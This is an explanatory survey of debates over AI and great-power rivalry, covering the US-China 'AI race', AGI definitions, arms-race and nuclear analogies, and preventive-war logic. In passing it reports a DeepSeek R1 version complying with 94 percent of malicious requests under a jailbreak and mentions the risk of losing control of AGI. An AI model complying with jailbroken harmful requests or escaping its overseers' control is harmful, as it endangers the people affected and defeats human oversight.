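# How the Public and Experts Link AI to Great-Power Conflict and Superintelligence

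## What the debate is about and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a subject of great-power politics since the mid-2010s. A great power is a state strong enough to affect security worldwide; in this debate the term mainly means the United States, China and Russia. Politicians, company leaders, researchers and journalists disagree about how more capable AI will affect relations between such states. A good part of the disagreement arises because people use terms such as "race" and "AGI" to mean different things.

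An early use of the phrase "AI arms race" was a warning in a 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The signatories, prominent AI and robotics researchers, asked whether humanity would start such a race or prevent it, as Paul Scharre, a scholar of military technology, recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Ten years after the letter, the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson collect similar language from both American parties, including a warning from the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer that a country behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing for AI supremacy in a contest one of them will win.

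### One event, four framings

A framing is a way of presenting a subject that makes some aspects of it more noticeable than others. In the standard account, *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that frames typically define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example was the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

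Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. When they described the guaranteed outcome as 200 people saved, 72 percent of subjects chose it, but only 22 percent did when they described it as 400 people dead.

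In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced it as an ordinary product launch. R1 performed on par with o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. Anyone could download and modify R1 under a free licence, and DeepSeek's own service charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output.

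A week later, news coverage of R1 was about markets and trade. Meyer reported in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025) that American stocks had lost over $1 trillion in value. President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" and threatened new tariffs on chips from Taiwan the same day. He also saw a benefit, since cheaper methods meant spending less.

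Some members of Congress treated DeepSeek as a security threat. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the national security adviser to consider tighter export controls on chips and a bar on most federal purchases of Chinese AI, as the committee announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025). Their letter focused on chips, user data and market share, but by April Moolenaar was calling DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal", in a statement that PYMNTS quoted in *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. In January 2026 he wrote, in a letter that the committee published, that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company.

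In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that R1 itself was unremarkable and that DeepSeek's low costs were about what the existing trend in prices would predict. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. But he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027, and argued that access to millions of chips would decide whether China had it too. He therefore called for stricter export controls.

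These accounts hardly contradict each other on the facts, but they differ on the remedy and in what they leave out. The committee warned in its letter that DeepSeek stores user data in China, which is true of its online service but not of a copy of R1 that a firm downloads and runs on its own machines. DeepSeek praised the free licence in its announcement but didn't mention the data storage. Columbia Journalism Review observed that much of the press chose the geopolitical reading, an impression that can be tested by counting news stories.

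### AGI, superintelligence and what might follow

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Others define it differently. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its mental skills. They measure this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people and score the result from 0 to 100 percent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it more loosely as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because human cognition is not very general, and adds that Hassabis's wording seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking.

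Whether AGI exists can depend on how it is defined. The systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025 fell short of the standard of a well-educated adult because their abilities were so uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes high proficiency in knowledge-heavy domains but critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. The same systems might have counted as AGI under a definition that let strengths make up for gaps. A politician's promise to reach AGI first therefore means little unless the politician specifies a test for it.

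Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many AI company leaders expect performance to keep rising predictably with computing power and data. If it does, he writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical.

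An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Progress accelerates only if each round of improvement adds more research ability than the next round requires. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the slow arrival of superintelligence gives states and societies time to adapt, while an explosion may not.

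MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical production. This would matter to great powers even without new inventions, because an economy that could build a thousand times more warheads would make nuclear war far more destructive. They suggest that authoritarian states might grow their industry faster, by saving more or ignoring environmental rules, and so take power from democracies.

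A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who put the threshold at advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Nuclear weapons make that threshold very hard to reach. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives one requirement: superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten credible retaliation. A state could build remarkable AI and still fail to do that. The leading state might also gain no decisive military advantage if AI's diffusion, its spread into everyday use by firms, governments and households, happened gradually across many economies, as it did with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution.

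### Three things called a race

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable models. They race each other for customers, researchers and investment. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that profit drives this competition, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success.

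States also compete over AI as a technology, including chips, energy, talent and the speed of adoption. It is much harder to tell who is ahead in this competition. CEPA notes that analysts agree so little on which statistics matter that selective use of them can support almost any story. It is also unclear what winning would mean. The AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, whose endpoint was the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no such endpoint and that a leader's advances soon help its rivals, who copy them or learn from a release that a method works. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models could succeed. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, the German researchers Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose the name "geopolitical innovation race" for this kind of competition. Their research group, PEASEC,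 describes it as a mixture of economic, security and status motives, with chances to cooperate that states seldom take.

"Arms race" is a narrower term for rival states building up weapons in response to each other. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic factors. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, annual growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

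### The dispute over "arms race" and the nuclear analogy

Most scholars who have considered the matter decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race. Sophia Hatz (2025) found broad agreement on this point in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, people use it across the whole economy, and its effects depend on how widely they adopt it. AI competition therefore includes products that are not weapons, such as a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's chatbot.

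For military applications, however, Hatz finds scholars willing to speak of arms-race dynamics. An army that buys autonomous drones because its rival has them is behaving much as navies did with battleships. In *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, Eslami, Vieira and colleagues apply the term "arms race" to AI in command systems and military doctrine.

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" even here. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. This is a strong argument by Wallace's test, because doubling the $5 billion in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of total defence spending. The argument is weaker if an arms race can take place within a single class of weapons, because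 AI's share of one country's budget does not show how fast each side's military AI spending is growing.

Scharre worries that the competition will lead officials who believe they are in a race to field systems before testing them properly. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

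The comparison with nuclear weapons raises a similar difficulty. Those who make the comparison argue that both technologies could cause harm on a large scale, have civilian and military uses, and matter strategically. Their critics answer that AI is software, which is hard to detect and easy to copy, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of its danger. Private companies also play a far larger role in AI than in nuclear weapons. Segal reports over $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research spending in fiscal year 2025.

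Hatz still defends the analogy, because many of its uses do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. That is a useful warning to anyone drafting an AI treaty, even though the technologies differ. The analogy is more likely to mislead when people use it to argue for developing AI quickly. *The Manhattan Trap* observes that the case for racing depends on superintelligence being, like the bomb, a single development that shifts the balance of power at once.

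### The security dilemma and preventive war

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, even if no one wants a conflict. If one army hands decisions to machines to gain speed, its rival has a reason to do the same, and both may end up with less control over escalation and no advantage. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create the dilemma, because each side sees the other's investment as aggressive and responds, and the response is then taken as proof that the race is real.

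A preventive war is one that a state starts because it fears being weaker later. It differs from a pre-emptive strike, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the idea to AI, arguing that leaders who expect a rival to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power may act against that rival while they still can. Fear of decline does not by itself explain a war, because states that both expect heavy losses have reason to bargain instead.

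### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

In late 2026 the United States led in AI and China was its only close competitor. The most capable public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models were some months behind, although Chinese developers led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The available counts are older but fit this picture. Segal reports that the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. These figures don't measure diffusion or show whether China's leaders are aiming for superintelligence.

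### Five views

Some strategists and company leaders believe that the first power to build advanced AI could turn a short lead into lasting dominance. Others fear that the competition could start a great-power war, above all if a rival seems likely to pull ahead. A third group expects superintelligence to remake the world whoever builds it, so they think which country builds it matters less than whether anyone can control it. Those who see AI as a general-purpose technology expect ordinary politics and economics to shape its effects, mostly as it spreads slowly and unevenly. Critics argue that the race with China is largely a story, and that its promoters gain money, influence or lighter regulation from it.

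## The view that the first power to advanced AI gains a lasting advantage

The belief that one power could win lasting dominance through AI rests on a chain of claims. Its advocates seldom set out the whole chain in one place, but between them they have supplied all of it:

1. A state can turn more capable AI into economic and military power.
2. Progress speeds up near the frontier, because AI does more and more of the research that improves AI.
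3. A lead therefore widens, whereas in most technologies rivals catch up.
4. Such a lead would be dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian rival.
5. Democracies must therefore get ahead and stay ahead.

The view that the leader will dominate the world depends on every claim holding in full, but the view that it is better for democracies to lead requires much less, because even a temporary lead could be worth having. This weaker view is enough to support many of the policies that advocates recommend, such as export controls.

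### Where the claims came from

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its central idea, the decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom was writing about AI projects of any kind, including private ones. He reasoned that close competitors in technology are usually some months or a few years apart, so if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one started. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would gain a decisive lead. Politicians who repeat his conclusion usually don't mention that it depends on how fast AI improves.

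In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". In a less quoted part of his remarks, he added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. Lawfare notes that people still often portray the race to AGI as a contest whose winner will "rule the world".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, brought the idea into official advice in the United States. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead in chips. The commissioners treated AI as a broad source of military and economic strength, so their case did not depend on superintelligence. SCSP (2025), the think tank Schmidt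 founded to continue the commission's work, went further and urged programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the competition for AGI.

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, had already called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI and data-centre companies would receive multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies a "DX rating", its highest priority for scarce goods. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. They also wrote that a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, would tip the balance of power, but it is disputed whether AGI has such advantages.

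### How better AI would become power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to fill in the missing steps in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would then automate factories too, and the leading power's economy might grow by tens of percent a year.

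Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

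The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War works only if military progress speeds up enormously. If a century of progress happened in a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 years that separated the armies in 1991. Manufacturing and testing would have to speed up too, because the coalition won with equipment it already had in large numbers. Even if a superintelligence designed a perfect missile interceptor, someone would still have to build thousands of them.

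This matters least for cyberattacks, since software needs no factory. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, uses the company's Claude Mythos Preview as its example. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. This is a good argument that being first matters but a weaker one that the advantage lasts, since the Firefox case also shows defenders using the model to fix the vulnerabilities an attacker would need.

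There is some evidence that China's armed forces want to use current models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes purchasing documents from the People's Liberation Army. In August 2025 one unit requested a system that used a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another document requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. These are requests, so they don't show whether the systems work. Anthropic goes further, describing DeepSeek models as "deployed" to coordinate such vehicles. It expects a government to field new capabilities of this kind within weeks.

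Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security aide, gives a more cautious account in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that possessing AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, because a state would still have to turn it into practical results. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises the five channels through which he thinks AGI could shift power:

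- faster growth and more productive capacity
- greater influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of the systems
- wider political consequences

Being first to advanced AI could also hurt the leader. A country that loses control of its AGI may be worse off for having built it first, and a government whose economy changes very quickly may face unrest at home. Anthropic similarly lists "resilience", or political stability during the economic transition, as one of four fronts of the competition. The other three are the intelligence of models, their adoption at home and their distribution abroad.

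American officials stress the economic channel most. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how many poorer countries caught up with rich ones over the past 25 years, and predicts that generative AI will begin a new wave of growth in the United States. It quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. Faster growth would add to American power over time, but this is very different from the sudden military dominance that Aschenbrenner describes.

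### Why a lead might widen

Leads in technology usually shrink because copying is easier than discovering. Anthropic argues that AI will be different because of computing power. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. As models take over more of the research, the best model also helps build its successor. Amodei had already written in his essay on DeepSeek that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

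The United States has a large lead over China in AI chips. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. By one estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it closed the remaining loopholes in its export controls. Anthropic thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

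Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, accused Anthropic of dogmatism in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* because he thinks the company will not consider contrary evidence. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic does address the objections that export controls will speed up China's own chipmaking and push its companies to find more efficient methods. But it gives each objection only a few sentences, and it says more about why chips matter than about how quickly a lead in models would fade.

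*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examined that question with an economic model. In the model, a leading economy competes with a follower, and gaps open or close between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. Imitation and the difficulty of investing a great deal quickly both help the follower.

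The balance between these forces determines whether a lead grows or shrinks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, feedback lengthens the lead by 20 percent a year, and imitation shortens it by 30 percent. The lead then shrinks by 10 percent a year, to about seven months after five years. If the two rates are swapped, the same 12-month lead grows to about 19 months.

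Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found the same split. In some the lead faded, while in others a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to cause dominance, but feedback from use and profits could also cause it alone. This supports the case for racing, because doubting that AI will rapidly improve itself is not enough reason to dismiss lasting dominance. But a follower could delay or avoid the slower kind of dominance by acting early, whereas an intelligence explosion was hard to counter once it had begun.

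The simulations do not show which outcome is more likely. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly, works reliably and stays under control. No government could count on any of this. Segal therefore advises the United States to prepare for an uncertain distribution of AI power, in which the leading companies are themselves powerful actors.

### Why advocates fear a Chinese lead

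Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit by automating surveillance and repression. Aschenbrenner imagines a robot army and police force that obey a single leader perfectly, which would end coups and popular uprisings. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence might be the first to become permanent.

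Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, and prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes. This argument is more careful than most talk of winning the AI race, but an elected leader with a perfectly obedient robot army could also escape correction. Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitutional tradition would prevent this.

Advocates also argue that a lead makes AI safer, because neither of two evenly matched countries would dare to pause for testing. Aschenbrenner says a two-month lead leaves no margin, while a country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it by delaying six months at a critical moment. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when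 a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 percent for American models.

The argument that a lead gives time for safety testing is hard to reconcile with the argument that it brings dominance. A leader would be very reluctant to spend six months on testing if a few months could decide who rules the world, and if it can safely spend that long, the exact length of the lead matters less than advocates often suggest. Aschenbrenner proposes building a lead long enough for both purposes, but a leader can't be sure how far behind its rival is. Stokes points out that AI is in many ways harder for intelligence agencies to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres and skilled staff all have civilian uses.

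Amodei and Aschenbrenner both propose that the leader use its advantage to strike a bargain with its rivals. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules on safety and the spread of dangerous weapons. He thinks a treaty before that point is fanciful, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Amodei has since called for the leading companies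 to slow down, but he still wants democracies to stay ahead.

### Two races with opposite chip policies

People who agree that America must win the AI race often disagree about whether it should sell chips to China. Some think the race is to build AGI, which they expect within a few years. They want to keep chips from China because chips are scarce and necessary for building AGI, so selling them would help a rival win. Others think the race is to supply the technology that the rest of the world uses. In their view, every chip an American company sells adds to America's lead, and refusing to sell to China gives Huawei a protected market of over a billion people.

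The AI Action Plan of 2025 leans towards diffusion. It aims at "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that work together. But The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* treats the same plan as an example of denial and containment. Both readings have some basis, since the plan recommends exports to allies and stricter enforcement of export controls against China. Anthropic also supports both policies. CNAS (2025) discusses a similar choice for American policy, between a global AI ecosystem under American leadership and a more restrictive "compute containment".

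The two approaches conflict over chip sales to China. President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended sales of a weaker chip in 2025 by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. But analysts at the Center for a New American Security argue in *Sharper* (2026), a digest of their work, that selling H200s threatens a key advantage American AI has over China's.

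Which side is right depends largely on how soon AGI will arrive and whether Chinese buyers would otherwise use Chinese chips. A market that America might lose in ten years matters little if the contest ends in two. If Huawei can make only a few percent of what Nvidia makes, American sales mostly add to China's total computing power and displace few Chinese chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own. This is decent evidence for denying China chips in the short run, but weaker evidence for doing so into the 2030s, when a protected Huawei might have improved a great deal. Both policies also have commercial backers, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes.

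### Copying, theft and the time they take

To gain a lasting advantage, the leader must turn its better models into power before rivals copy them. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead at two to three months, down from an assumed year or more, despite strict export controls. Anthropic says the lead is "at least several months". Both estimates are much shorter than the time armed forces normally need to buy a new weapon.

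Anthropic's critics think the small gap shows that AI is easy to copy. Anthropic replies that Chinese companies have kept up by smuggling American chips, by renting them in foreign data centres, which American export law did not then cover, and by "distillation attacks", in which they use thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. It argues that the lead would grow if the United States stopped all this. That is plausible, but a lasting lead would then depend on how well governments can enforce the rules. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

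*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website Kritik Bakis, separates how easily rivals could catch up from how powerful AI will become. This distinction is useful because even if superintelligence is possible, it might bring no lasting advantage if rivals could steal it a month later.

Aschenbrenner expects China to try to steal American algorithms, and he thinks it could do so easily unless the laboratories greatly improve their security. He says someone could explain the most important ones in a one-hour call. To the objection that thieves would lack the practical know-how to use them, he answers that Chinese companies already know how to train large models. But the easier theft is, the shorter any lead will be, including a Chinese one. His argument for a lasting advantage therefore holds only if the laboratories become secure or the intelligence explosion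 is too fast for a thief to catch up.

So far politics has not gone as Aschenbrenner hoped. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts that had dates attached and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed.

Stokes considers the opposite case, in which China builds AGI first. He recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer Chinese technology or acquire it secretly, and warns that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for this kind of work for decades. The advice makes sense only if the country in second place can still catch up, and China could presumably use the same methods to catch up if the United States were first.

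A lead also does not protect against some dangers. In *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, Daniel Remler argues that policymakers should measure the absolute capabilities of Chinese systems instead of thinking about a relative "AI race". A Chinese model that helps someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if an American model could provide better help.

### From leading to dominating

Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a marginal lead in AI models, even if it lasts, becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. China is strong in several of these areas. According to The Cipher Brief, it accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

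Advocates of this view acknowledge that China has strengths of its own. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Their best reply is that superintelligence would fix America's weaknesses by designing better factories and robots to run them. That may be true, but existing factories would have to build the first of those robots, and the country with more factories could build more of them. An industrial explosion could therefore favour a close follower with a large industrial base over a leader with a small one.

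It is also hard to tell from current tests whether a lead has any military value. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or change the outcome of a conflict. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks their exact nature is uncertain.

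The hardest obstacle to a lasting advantage is the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also argues that a large gap in AI could weaken deterrence.

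None of this is impossible, but it would be extremely difficult. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, using methods it had never tried against a real opponent, and a single missed submarine could kill millions of people. Its rival would also have time to respond with more warheads, better-hidden launchers or AI of its own. A leader might manage such an attack after a long intelligence explosion, but a lead of a few months at the present pace would not be enough.

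Bauschard raises two further difficulties. If AI became powerful enough to make industry, alliances and nuclear weapons irrelevant, the United States might no longer control it. China would also react before the United States had gained an overwhelming advantage. Aschenbrenner expects this too, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" before the leader gained a permanent lead.

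## The view that competition over AI could start a great-power war

If a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. People who fear such a war need to assume less than people who want to win the race, because the war could start even if the advantage isn't real, as long as a government with nuclear weapons believes in it.

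In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, and Elon Musk then warned that the race for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* quotes both remarks. Scholars have since worked out several ways such a war could begin.

### Ferguson's comparison with the atomic monopoly

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson made an especially alarming case in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies and the other between the United States and China. A day later he took the argument to a wider audience in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), an essay for The Free Press.

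Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He likens the bomb to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For example, it found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months, so Ferguson reasons that the United States had such a weapon for at least six months while China did not. Xi Jinping might then expect the Americans to use their advantage before China finished its military build-up, and decide to move first, most likely against Taiwan and its chip factories.

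This argument can hold even if AI has not yet transformed warfare. Ferguson thinks that press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's role in the 2026 American strikes on Iran, but that they still frightened America's adversaries.

The atomic comparison is less alarming than Ferguson makes it. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the four years of the American atomic monopoly, although it had far more to fear than China has from a model that finds software flaws. Ferguson answers that Harry Truman's government showed a self-restraint that he does not see in Washington now. But an American lead that will close within 18 months also gives China a reason to wait. His argument works only if Beijing expects an attack within those months, or expects each new American model to reopen the gap. His evidence of Chinese alarm is thin. He cites an article in which Chen Yixin, the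 head of State Security, called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection of strategic assets, but a government that was merely prudent would call for the same things.

Ferguson proposes détente based on an arms control agreement that covers AI. He thinks China needs talks now because it is behind, whereas the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up in nuclear forces. He wants the United States and China to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s. He also wants American companies to stop releasing increasingly advanced models to the public. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought a treaty was unrealistic until the United States had clearly won.

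### Why a state that expects to weaken might fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both should do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) found essentially two reasons why rational governments might fail to agree: they have private information that they want to hide or distort, and they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. The second reason is the one that matters for preventive war.

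Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes everything, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, and each side loses 0.1 to the damage of war. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave the first state between 0.4 and 0.6.

Now suppose the second state has an AI project that will cut the first state's chance of winning to 0.2. After that, the second state would rather fight than concede more than 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The first state can get 0.4 by fighting now and at most 0.3 by waiting, so it fights. The second state would be willing to promise it 0.4 permanently, but would have no reason to keep the promise after growing stronger, and no court could enforce it. In general, a state does better by fighting now than by waiting when its chance of winning will fall by more than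 the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2.

Nuclear weapons change the result. If each side would lose as much in a war as the whole prize is worth, their combined losses are 2, counting the prize as 1. A state's chance of winning can't fall by more than 1, so a rational state would never start a preventive war, however badly it expected to fare later.

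The project might also fail, so the first state should multiply the fall by the probability that the project succeeds. At even odds the expected fall is 0.15, which is less than 0.2, so even a war with small losses is no longer worth fighting. In this example the first state attacks only if it thinks the project has more than a two-thirds chance of success. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reach a similar conclusion without a calculation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think a government would be most tempted to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

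The example makes some strong assumptions:

- Each state acts as a single calculating person.
- Both states agree on the odds.
- A war settles the matter for good and stops the rival's AI project.
- The period before the shift is too short to matter.

Relaxing the last assumption shows why speed matters. If the years before the shift accounted for at least a seventh of everything at stake, the rising state could prevent war by giving up the whole prize during those years. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) therefore traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. It also describes a slower route, in which a state goes to war because deterring a threat year after year would cost more than trying to remove it. An AI race that required ever more spending might also lead to war in this way.

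People who take the danger of war seriously have two good replies to the point about the harm a nuclear war would do. First, the harm in the example is relative to what is at stake. If a rival's superintelligence threatened a country's survival, its leaders might not think a nuclear war much worse. Second, governments seldom choose nuclear war outright. They choose actions that carry some risk of it, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

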